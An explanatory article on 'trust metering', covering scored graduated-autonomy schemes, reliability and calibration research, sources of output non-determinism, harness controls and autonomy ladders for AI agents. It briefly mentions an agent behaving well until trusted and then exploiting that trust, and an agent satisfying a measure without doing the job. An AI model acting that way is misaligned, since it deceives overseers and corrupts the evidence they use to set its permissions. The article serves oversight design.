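# Trust metering for AI agents: measuring confidence and autonomy to decide how much an agent may do alone

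## What is trust metering?

Trust metering means measuring how reliable, confident and independent an AI agent is, and using the result to set its permissions. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions towards a goal, usually over several steps. It can query a database, edit a file or pay out money, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. An operator measures the agent's behaviour, compares the measurement with a threshold, and then grants or withdraws permission to act without human review. The term is descriptive, and other names for the practice include graduated autonomy, progressive trust and earned autonomy.

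The usual alternative to trust metering is software that offers only "allowed" and "ask first," with no middle ground. Schachter, in *Earned Autonomy*, compares an agent with a new employee, who doesn't need permission for every email but doesn't get the company credit card on the first day. Schachter writes that when every action needs approval, reviewers read the first requests carefully and later approve them without looking. Removing approval entirely lets mistakes through. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that an agent with less oversight has more room to misread what the user wanted and act on the misreading.

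AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post from Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a design with all three steps. Software scores an agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. An agent that scores 40 or less may only read and list records. Above 90 it has full access, and people audit its actions afterwards. Every new agent starts at the lowest access level, whatever its test results. It moves up only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for the whole window of 50 actions, and it moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a floor. AWS offers these weights and boundaries as a starting template and gives no trial results for them, so the post shows how such a scheme works but is not evidence for where to set the boundaries.

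Other designs keep a person in the third step. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, a draft submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols, begins with two agents that hold identical credentials, one that went into service yesterday and one that has completed 200 sessions over three months. An ordinary access system treats them alike. Under Sato's proposal, software scores each agent's past behaviour and recommends changes to its authority. A person must approve any increase, but reductions may happen automatically. While an agent is idle, its score drifts back towards a neutral starting value, because good work six months ago is weak evidence of how the agent will behave today.

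### A refund agent

In a fictional example, a shop uses an agent to decide refund requests. The agent works in six steps: it reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the payment and delivery records, finds the refund rule that applies, decides whether to approve or refuse, and carries out the decision. Human review costs $4 per decision. A wrong decision costs $80 on average, whether the agent approves a refund the shop didn't owe or refuses one it did. The shop faces a common problem. Reviewing every decision is too expensive if the agent rarely errs, but reviewing none is too expensive if it errs often. The two costs determine the error rate at which the better choice changes.

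The AI model is only one part of this agent. Engineers call everything else the harness: the instructions, the tools for looking up orders and paying refunds, the permissions, the checks and the feedback. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article for programmers, gives the equation "Agent = Model + Harness". Any measurement of the refund agent therefore covers the model and harness together. If the shop swaps the model, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool, its old records describe a somewhat different agent. This is why AWS's design requires new tests before release whenever the instructions, configuration or tool definitions change.

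Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts alone, but people use the word for different things. Possible autonomy is what the agent could do alone. The refund agent, for example, may be technically able to process a claim of any size. Permitted autonomy is what the shop allows it to do alone, perhaps only claims below a certain amount. Exercised autonomy is what it actually does alone, which may be less than it is permitted if staff keep stepping in. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is about permitted autonomy, since it treats the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, concerns exercised autonomy. Trust metering sets permitted autonomy, and an operator can hardly set it well without measuring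 possible and exercised autonomy.

### Trust, reliability and confidence

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent without checking it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the agent that would justify that reliance. In *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, Chien and Danks (2025) distinguish whether someone trusts a system from whether they should. They also treat trustworthiness as relative to a person's values and the context. The refund agent might be trustworthy for a shop that wants its strict policy applied to the letter, and less so for a customer who hopes for leniency.

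Reliability is how dependably an agent behaves as required, across repeated runs and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, using four dimensions drawn from aviation, nuclear power and car-making: consistency (the agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated), robustness (it copes with faults and reworded instructions), predictability (its confidence indicates when it is likely to fail) and safety (its failures do limited harm). According to the paper, all four are independent of raw capability, so high capability doesn't guarantee reliability, and a less capable agent can still be reliable within its limits.

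An average success rate doesn't show which kinds of decisions an agent gets wrong. Suppose two refund agents each get 10% of decisions wrong. The first makes mistakes only on orders that customers paid for partly with a gift card, while the second makes them on all kinds of orders. The shop can send gift-card orders to a person and let the first agent handle the rest, but it has no similar rule for the second.

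Confidence is an estimate of the probability that one answer, step or task is or will be correct. About nine in ten decisions given 90% confidence should turn out right. Researchers call this match between confidence and results calibration. In a task with several steps, the estimate can cover the current step or the whole task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent states at each step the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far. The paper uses this instead of asking whether the current step is correct, because long tasks allow many valid routes. For example, the refund agent can check the delivery and payment records in either order.

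These properties don't always occur together. Suppose the refund agent makes one error in 200 decisions, and that error is the first thing a new manager sees it do. The manager may distrust the agent and keep paying $4 to review every decision, even though the agent is reliable. Chien and Danks explain that a single failure can cast doubt on all of a system's past and future outputs. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which the owner of a self-driving car that is safe 99% of the time may stop taking precautions, despite having no sign of when the car will be unsafe.

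Agents are often wrong even when they are confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 programming tasks and asked other agents, built on the same models, to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it succeeded. Reviewers using GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but the true success rate was 35%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. Even when Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, the work succeeded only about a fifth of the time, so an operator who relied on those estimates to release work would have released mostly failures. Users report the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures that people report when they delegate work to agents, counts 237 cases of unwarranted certainty, 3.6% of its total. One user said that a confidently wrong answer is worse than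 no answer.

### Where non-determinism comes from

Non-determinism means that the same request can produce different outputs on different runs. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* puts it first among the reasons programmers hesitate to trust code from an AI model. Most of this non-determinism comes from how a language model generates text.

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

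pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is a setting called temperature. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process starts again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. (In a real model each action's name would take several tokens.)

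| Next action | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and denies the request outright in about two. A different token, which in a chatbot may only change the wording, can lead an agent to take a different action. That action returns different information, which becomes part of the input to the next step. Two runs of the refund agent that differ by one token in the second step can therefore end with different decisions in the fifth.

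Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the top token, and at temperature zero the program always takes the token with the highest score. The output often still differs between runs, even though nothing random remains in that choice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero on one large model. The runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged over Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

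The cause lies in how computers do arithmetic. They store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so each addition is rounded slightly and the order of additions affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Many engineers blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. The variation comes from batch size. A server processes many users' requests together to save time, and its routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size varies with the load on the server, so an answer can depend on how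 many other people are using the service.

Rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 prediction steps of a small model, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores lay within 0.05 of each other, and a repeat run without batching changed nothing. But small rates add up over a long answer, and 53.8% of answers to school mathematics problems differed in at least one token with and without batching. The effect is also easy to miss. For one model, batching changed the scores in about 54% of steps when 8 or 16 texts of 384 tokens were batched together, but in none when the texts were 512 tokens long, so a team that tested only the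 longer texts would wrongly conclude that its system was deterministic.

Engineers can reduce or remove this source of variation, but the model becomes slower or less accurate. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers by using routines that keep the order of additions fixed, but a test load that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to separate their top two scores more widely, which lowered the share of differing answers to 38.1% but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Neither method addresses the sources of variation outside the model that Hydari and Iqbal list: live databases, web pages that change, tools that time out and providers that update a model without notice. Fixing the random numbers lets engineers replay a run under matched conditions, but it cannot keep a customer's order record from changing between runs.

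### What one passed test proves

A conventional function that computes a refund from a price and a date returns the same amount for the same inputs, so one passing test shows that the case works until somebody changes the code or its surroundings. Some conventional tests pass and fail erratically, usually because of timing or a network, and programmers treat that as a defect to repair. An agent's behavior normally varies between runs, so a pass shows only that one run succeeded. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the agent wrongly denies a request about once in fifty runs at temperature 1. A tester who tried that request ten times would have a more than 80% chance of seeing no denial.

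Full determinism would not restore the old guarantee either, because it only ensures the same answer to identical wording, and customers phrase the same request in different ways. An agent may handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan", so Rabanser and colleagues test agents on such rephrasings. A deterministic agent can also repeat the same mistake every time.

Rare faults are harder still to find by trying the system out. Chien and Danks imagine a system that produces something unusual once in 10,000 outputs, which a single user could work with for a long time without noticing. Hydari and Iqbal advise operators to collect success rates, the variation between runs and the points where runs diverge. They also recommend logging the whole trajectory, meaning every action and its result, because an agent can issue a correct refund without ever checking the delivery record.

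## Why would autonomy need to be measured?

An operator could avoid the work of collecting success rates and logs by setting an agent's permissions once and leaving them alone. The reasons for measuring come from research on how people supervise machines, early attempts to write trust into software, and the engineering of feedback. Programmers returned to these ideas in February 2026 under the name "harness engineering". None of the writers discussed here explicitly argued that people must measure an agent's autonomy before they can control it. That argument is a reconstruction from their work, and parts of it fail.

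### Matching trust to the machine

The cruise ship Royal Majesty once drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. In some paper mills, operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use both cases to introduce a review of research on how people rely on machines. They call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse when people reject what it can do. They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

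Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, since an operator may trust a machine and still lack the time to switch it on. They judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration here means how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A manager's trust has poor resolution if it is nearly the same for an agent that errs once in 200 decisions as for one that errs once in ten. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. With high specificity, the manager would trust the refund agent on ordinary card payments but not on gift-card orders.

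Trust and reliance also affect each other. People come to trust a machine mostly by watching it work, and they usually have to rely on it before they can watch it. If they distrust it, they leave it switched off, so they learn nothing new about it and keep distrusting it even if it has improved. If they trust it highly, they check it less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. According to Lee and See, a small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to use fully automatic control and another fully manual.

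Performance is hardest to check in machines that act. Operators can compare a system that only supplies information with the raw data, whether or not they rely on it. But they can't see how well an automatic pump controller performs unless they let it run the pump. Similarly, they can't see how well a refund agent performs unless they let it pay out money.

Trust also changes with a delay. Lee and See describe the change with a first-order differential equation, in which trust moves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The simplest equation of this kind is:

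dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

Here T is the operator's trust, C is the level that the machine's current performance would justify, and τ sets the speed of adjustment. If the machine's performance changes permanently, about 37% of the gap between T and C remains after time τ. In experiments with simulated plants, a time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automatic control. Other studies in the review found that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Researchers disagreed about the reliability below which trust collapses, with estimates of 60%, 70% and 90% for different systems.

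Lee and See recommend that designers show operators a machine's past performance and how it depended on the situation, so that operators can correct how much they trust it. Trust metering instead uses that record to change the machine's permissions. The closest method in their review is adaptive automation, which shifts a task between person and machine. In one flight simulation, participants who took over an engine-monitoring task for ten minutes were much better at detecting automation failures afterwards. The aim was still to reduce people's overtrust in the machine.

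### Trust as a number

*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis (Marsh, 1994), gave software agents a formula for deciding whether to cooperate with one another. Trust is a number from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1, which would be blind trust. Marsh excludes blind trust because it involves no consideration of the other party. Zero can mean that two agents have just met. Trust also has a separate value for each situation. For example, Marsh would trust a brother to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane.

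An agent cooperates if its trust in that situation is higher than a threshold:

trust in the situation = U × I × T

threshold = I × R / (C + T)

U is the usefulness of the outcome, I is the importance of the situation, T is the general trust built up from past dealings, R is the perceived risk and C is the other agent's perceived competence. Suppose a shop's stock agent must decide whether to act on the refund agent's report that a parcel is on its way back. With U = 0.8, I = 0.5 and T = 0.5, trust in the situation is 0.2. If R is 0.2 and C is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.09, so the stock agent accepts the report. If R rises to 0.6, the threshold rises to about 0.27, so it refuses.

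AWS's graduated scheme also compares its score, which is out of 100, with a threshold. Marsh's formula has serious faults, several of which Marsh points out. When C + T is negative, a higher risk lowers the threshold, which Marsh calls "clearly nonsensical". Two negative values multiply to a positive one, so a distrusted agent in a harmful situation can receive positive trust. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out, although Marsh meant important situations to require more trust.

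The meaning of the number is also unclear. Marsh acknowledges that one agent may consider a trust of 0.5 high while another considers it average. In most of Marsh's experiments, general trust rose by 10% when both agents cooperated and fell by 10% when the other agent defected. Percentage changes shrink as trust approaches zero, so an agent that started out slightly trusted could never become distrusted. Marsh therefore tried fixed steps of 0.05 instead. Neither rule ties a trust of 0.5 to an observed rate of good behaviour, which later methods such as subjective logic are designed to do.

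Marsh also saw that an agent that knows the trust formula could behave well until it is highly trusted and then exploit that trust. In the thesis, he discusses one possible safeguard, the computer scientist Naftaly Minsky's "law-governed" systems, in which explicit rules apply however much the agents trust each other. Researchers were therefore considering fixed limits alongside numerical trust from early on.

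### How harness engineering began

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto began using the phrase "harness engineering" in early February 2026. Perkins, in *Harnessing AI for Production*, quotes his definition, in which the engineer responds whenever an agent makes a mistake by building a solution so that "the agent never makes that mistake again". Articles by Trivedy of the software company LangChain popularized the equation "Agent = Model + Harness" at about the same time, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents.

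*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from the straps that connect a horse to a cart, through the test harness that programmers use to run code under observation, to the suites that grade AI models on standard tasks. An agent harness differs from these because it acts while the agent is working. De Macedo's definition requires at least one control that doesn't depend on the model following instructions, such as a limit, a verification step or ordinary code that handles a sensitive job.

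*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which OpenAI published on 11 February, is the best-known early example. It describes how a team there built an internal software product with the company's coding agent, Codex, and no hand-written code. In five months Codex wrote about a million lines, and the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. When Codex failed, the engineers asked which tool, document or check it lacked and had Codex write it. They almost never told Codex to try harder.

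For example, the team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file. The file crowded out the task and quickly went out of date, so the engineers replaced it with about 100 lines that pointed to other documents. They also used linters, programs that check code against fixed rules, and put repair instructions in the error messages. Codex still copied poor patterns already in the code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, until they set agents to scan for such patterns, update quality grades and propose repairs.

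People on the team could review changes but didn't have to. Lopopolo writes that the project "crossed a meaningful threshold" when Codex became able to take a new feature from a single prompt to a finished change, but gives no number for it. The quality grades described parts of the product and its code, and Lopopolo reports no success rate for the agent, so the team seems to have extended the agent's autonomy by judgement as more of the checks were put in place.

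Six days later, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, responded in *Harness Engineering – first thoughts* (Böckeler, 2026). Böckeler observes that all the controls OpenAI describes serve the internal quality of the code. The account lacks "verification of functionality and behaviour", and tidy code can still do the wrong thing. Böckeler adds that OpenAI has an interest in persuading readers that AI can maintain software. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI's team gained trust in its agent by restricting it to particular structures and enforced boundaries, which meant giving up some flexibility.

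### Guides and sensors

A thermostat is an everyday example of feedback control. It measures a room's temperature, compares it with the chosen setting, and switches the heating on or off. A timer that runs the heating from six to eight every morning provides control without feedback, so the room gets too hot in a mild week.

Böckeler applied this idea to agents on 2 April in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, which replaced the memo. The article compares a harness to a "cybernetic governor", a device that keeps a system near a desired state. The harness does this with guides, which steer the agent before it acts and make a good first attempt more likely, and sensors, which observe the result and help the agent correct itself. An agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, and an operator who uses only guides never finds out whether they worked.

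Both guides and sensors may be computational or model-based (Böckeler calls the latter "inferential"). Computational controls are ordinary programs that run quickly and give dependable results. Model-based controls use an AI model, so they cost more and their results vary, but they can judge meaning. The refund examples in the table are invented.

| Control | In programming | For the refund agent |
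|---|---|---|
| Computational guide | A script that sets up a new project | A program that fills in the price and delivery date from the order |
| Model-based guide | Written coding conventions | The refund policy, with worked cases |
| Computational sensor | A test for forbidden links between parts of a program | A check that no refund exceeds the price paid |
| Model-based sensor | A second model that reviews the code | A second model that compares the decision with the customer's message |

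A person runs a slower loop around the whole system, improving the guides and sensors when the same fault occurs several times to make it less likely. Sensors that use few resources can run on every change, and those that use more can run later or at intervals.

Böckeler compared these controls with a list of common failures by coding agents. Computational sensors reliably find duplicated code, missing tests and departures from the planned structure. Model-based sensors find some problems that depend on what the code means, such as redundant tests. Neither kind reliably detects when an agent has misdiagnosed a fault, misunderstood an instruction or added features nobody needed. Sensors can't check whether the result is correct if people never specified clearly what they wanted.

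The weakest area is checking whether the software does what its users need. Most people who give coding agents high autonomy write a specification, check that the software passes AI-generated tests, and then try it by hand. Böckeler thinks this relies too much on the generated tests and is "not good enough yet" to reduce supervision and manual testing by much. A test can contain the same mistake as the code it checks. If the refund agent's model wrongly counts the return period from the day of purchase instead of from delivery, tests written by the same model may well confirm the error.

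Böckeler also asks what it means when a sensor never fires. The agent's work may be good, or the sensor may be unable to detect what is wrong with it. Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong. Ignoring false alarms, a sensor that catches 90% of errors has only about a 3% chance of raising no alarm in 200 decisions. If it catches 5% of errors, the chance is about 82%. A lack of alarms is therefore good evidence of good work only when the operator knows what share of errors the sensor catches. Programmers measure this for their tests through mutation testing, in which they put deliberate faults into a program and count how many the tests detect. Böckeler wants a comparable way to evaluate a whole harness. The shop could start by running its sensor on decisions already known to be wrong.

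### Does control need measurement?

Put together, these ideas suggest an argument:

- **Premise 1:** Control needs feedback.
- **Premise 2:** Feedback needs a measured quantity.
- **Conclusion:** People cannot control an agent's autonomy unless they measure it.

Earlier work supplies only parts of this. Lee and See describe a feedback loop that depends on an operator's attitude. Marsh compares a number with a threshold, but the number represents one agent's opinion of another. Böckeler's harness regulates a codebase, and the article contains no rule for raising or lowering an agent's permissions.

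Control doesn't always need feedback. The heating timer works without it, and so does a sandbox, which is a closed environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of systems for coding agents, lists sandboxes, permission tiers, sensors and human review as means of control. Suppose the shop's payment system rejects any refund above $50 and stops after 20 refunds a day. The agent can then pay out at most $1,000 a day, however often it errs. The system has to check the amount of each refund, but nobody has to measure the agent. Under De Macedo's definition, a limit also counts as a control.

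Such limits work only against the harms their designer thought of. The $50 cap, for example, doesn't help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. Still, the cap controls part of what the agent can do, and it uses no feedback, so the premise that all control needs feedback is false.

Feedback doesn't always need a number either. An operator's impression of a machine is feedback, for example. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, distinguishes between pass-or-fail checks, which can block work, and broader feedback, such as a written review, which only informs it. OpenAI's engineers turned review comments and users' bug reports into new documents and rules without scoring them first.

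A better reason to measure comes from research on operators, which finds that people's impressions of a machine are often a poor guide to how well it performs. Impressions lag behind changes in the machine, give too much weight to its worst moments, and stop improving once people stop using it. This evidence comes largely from simulated plants, cockpits and vehicles, so it may not carry over fully to language-model agents. But an agent that can fail differently on each run seems, if anything, harder to judge by impression.

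The shop may also measure the wrong quantity. Suppose it counts the refund decisions that go through without staff stepping in. This count measures exercised autonomy. It rises when the agent improves, but also when staff stop checking, which Lee and See's findings suggest they will do as their trust grows. If the shop loosened permissions whenever the count rose, it could give the agent more freedom because staff had stopped checking. The shop needs the rate of wrong decisions, which measures reliability, so measuring autonomy alone would not be enough. Even a well-chosen measure can lose its value if the agent learns to satisfy it without doing the job.

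The best reply in defense of measurement is that fixed limits bound the harm but give no basis for deciding when to loosen them. A $50 limit applies equally to an excellent agent and a terrible one, so the shop may be paying staff to decide hundreds of larger claims that the agent would get right, without knowing it. To raise the limit for a good reason, the shop needs evidence of how the agent performs. People can restrict autonomy without measuring anything, but they need some measure of reliability to adjust it well, which is a narrower conclusion than the original argument's.

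OpenAI's team did loosen control without reporting any such measure, but Lopopolo explains that corrections there were easy to make and waiting held up the work. He accepts that merging changes with so few checks would be irresponsible where work moves more slowly. If Codex broke something, another run could often repair it. A shop can't so easily recover money from a customer, so it has more to lose by guessing how much its agent may do alone.

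Limits and measurement can also support each other. An agent that is never allowed to act builds up no record, which is the problem Lee and See describe for machines that people leave switched off. The $50 limit lets the shop collect real decisions at a bounded cost. On larger claims, the agent could recommend a decision while staff make the final choice, and the shop could compare the two. Staff could then observe the agent without relying on it, as people can with a machine that only supplies information. A good record on small claims would still be weak evidence about large ones, which may involve different products and more determined fraud. To extend permission in steps, the shop would also need an ordered set of permissions, such as the levels of automation that researchers drew up for earlier machines.

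## Can autonomy be put on a scale?

Suppose the refund agent could decide claims of up to $500 as well as the shop's staff do. The shop lets it decide claims of up to $50, and staff still step in on a third of those. Its possible autonomy is $500, its permitted autonomy is $50, and its exercised autonomy is two thirds of the claims within that limit. Without any change to the shop's rules, a better model could raise the possible autonomy, or a new manager could halve the exercised autonomy by having staff step in more often.

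Researchers have built scales for permitted, exercised and possible autonomy, and these scales often use similar words and numbers for different things. Scales with numbered levels mostly rank how much an agent is permitted to do alone, and an agent's code also shows mainly what its developers permit. Usage logs record how much the agent does alone in practice, and tests on tasks of known length estimate how much it could do alone.

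### Ladders of permitted autonomy

The best-known early ladder comes from research on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Later researchers usually give the levels in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
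| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person |

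The refund agent is at level 5 if staff must approve each payment, and at level 7 if it pays first and then notifies them.

Most machines do several jobs, so a single number can't describe their autonomy. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a machine's work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The refund agent might look up orders and apply the refund rule without help, but only suggest a decision, then pay automatically once staff agree. The paper advises designers to choose levels by considering first the effects on people, including their workload, alertness and skills, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

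The Knight First Amendment Institute published a five-level autonomy scale for language-model agents by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). Each level is named after the role left to the user. The refund examples are invented.

| Level | User's role | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Staff decide each claim and ask the agent to find an order or summarise a rule |
| 2 | Collaborator | Staff and agent divide the work, and staff can take over at any point |
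| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the claim but asks staff for advice, such as whether damage looks genuine |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or when an action needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles every claim, and staff can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. To show this, they describe how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, would handle the same request at all five levels. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user browses. At level 5 it returns a finished report with its own data analysis and charts.

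The argument is more convincing for lowering autonomy than for raising it. A developer can always make a capable agent ask before every step, but a weak agent set to level 5 will act alone and fail. Feng, McDonald and Zhang reply that even a weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Capability therefore limits which levels are sensible for a given task, though it may not determine the level.

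They also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular model, instructions, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate, much as AWS's scheme requires new tests after such a change.

To find an agent's level, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a target success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting actions, then giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. Suppose the target is 95%, and the refund agent gets 90% of claims right alone, 93% with approvals and 96% with advice. It is then at level 3. If the shop installs a better model that gets 97% right alone, the agent becomes level 5, even though nobody has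 changed how it is supposed to involve staff. The test therefore measures how much the agent can do alone, which is useful to know before granting permission. But the ladder is based on keeping that separate from how much the agent is allowed to do alone.

Programmers have their own autonomy ladders. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, discusses one by the programmer Steve Yegge, which runs from using no AI to building an orchestrator, a program that directs many agents. Osmani thinks a single number was a fairly good guide to risk in early 2026, but that it now mixes how far one agent may go alone with how well a person can coordinate many agents. For example, it isn't obvious whether a programmer who runs ten agents and approves every edit belongs above or below one who lets a single agent work all night.

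Osmani therefore draws two axes, agency and orchestration, but still ranks six levels on a single scale. Levels 0 to 3 widen what one agent may do, from suggesting edits to pursuing a goal until it meets a measurable condition. Levels 4 and 5 add more agents. This brings back much of the problem with Yegge's ladder, because a cautious team with many agents still ranks above a bold programmer with one.

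Osmani's advice on choosing a level is more useful for trust metering. The level should depend on how well people can check and reverse the work, so a single programmer may use several levels in a day. A rewrite of payment software may justify more autonomy than a documentation task if the payment software has strong tests and changes to it are easy to undo, while the documentation task has no agreed source for what to write.

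Two ladders can also use the same number for different kinds of autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists five ladders side by side, including those for driving automation and medical robots. Level 4 on one means that an AI acts and then informs a person, which concerns permitted autonomy. Level 4 on another means that an AI can do tasks that would take a person about a day, which concerns possible autonomy. An agent could be at level 4 on either ladder and far from it on the other.

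### Why ranks cannot be averaged

Measurement theorists call a scale ordinal if its numbers give only an order. On a street, for example, house number 30 comes after number 20, but the numbers don't show how many metres lie between them. Any relabelling that preserves the order is equally good, so if a conclusion about agents changes under such a relabelling, it comes from the labels rather than the agents.

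An agent's average autonomy level depends on the numbers used to label the levels, even when their order stays the same. Suppose one refund agent handles half its claims at level 1 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's ladder and half at level 5, while another handles all its claims at level 3. Both average 3. If the five levels were instead labeled 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, the first agent would still average 3, but the second would average 4. With the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the first would average 5.5 and the second 3. A shop using these agents could therefore make either one look more autonomous just by changing the labels. It would do better to report the share of claims handled at each level.

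Subtracting one autonomy level from another doesn't measure a difference in risk, because the steps have no common unit. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, moving from level 5 to level 6 means that the machine acts unless somebody stops it. If the staff are at lunch, a level 6 agent will make a payment that a level 5 agent would hold for approval. Moving from level 7 to level 8 only changes whether staff are notified. Both moves are one step, but they differ greatly in risk. Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user to click "approve" first. The agents are a level apart, but their risks are about the same if users readily approve.

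These limits matter for any scheme that combines levels with other numbers. A rule such as "raise the agent one level for every 100 correct decisions" treats every step as equal. A shop can still use a ladder safely if it sets a separate condition for each step, because the conditions can account for differences between steps that the level numbers don't show.

### Reading permissions from code

Developers usually write an agent's permissions into its orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes text between the model, the tools and the user. Cihon and colleagues score this code without running the agent, which is cheaper than a live test and can't cause harm. They look at two properties, impact and oversight. Impact covers which actions the agent can take and in what environment. Oversight covers how its steps follow one another, when it consults a person, and how well people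 can see what it is doing. They give each of these five attributes a low, middle or high score for autonomy.

They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents. Much of the scoring consists of finding particular settings. One setting, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never", determines when an agent asks for human input. Another determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, which keeps it from directly altering the computer it runs on. Eight of the ten applications got the high score for actions, which means they could run code of any kind. Seven got it for human involvement, which means the agent never consults the user. None got it for visibility, because all ten kept at least some logs.

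Three researchers scored the applications independently, and the paper measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The overall score was 0.64, ranging from 0.30 for actions to 0.67 for how steps follow one another. Even the list of things an agent can do was hard to establish from the code, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework.

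The five scores don't combine into one. Composio, one of the applications, never consults the user but follows a fixed sequence of steps. GPT-Academic always consults the user but doesn't limit how long its agents may keep interacting. Which is more autonomous overall depends on how much weight somebody gives a human check compared with a fixed sequence, and nobody can determine that weight from the code.

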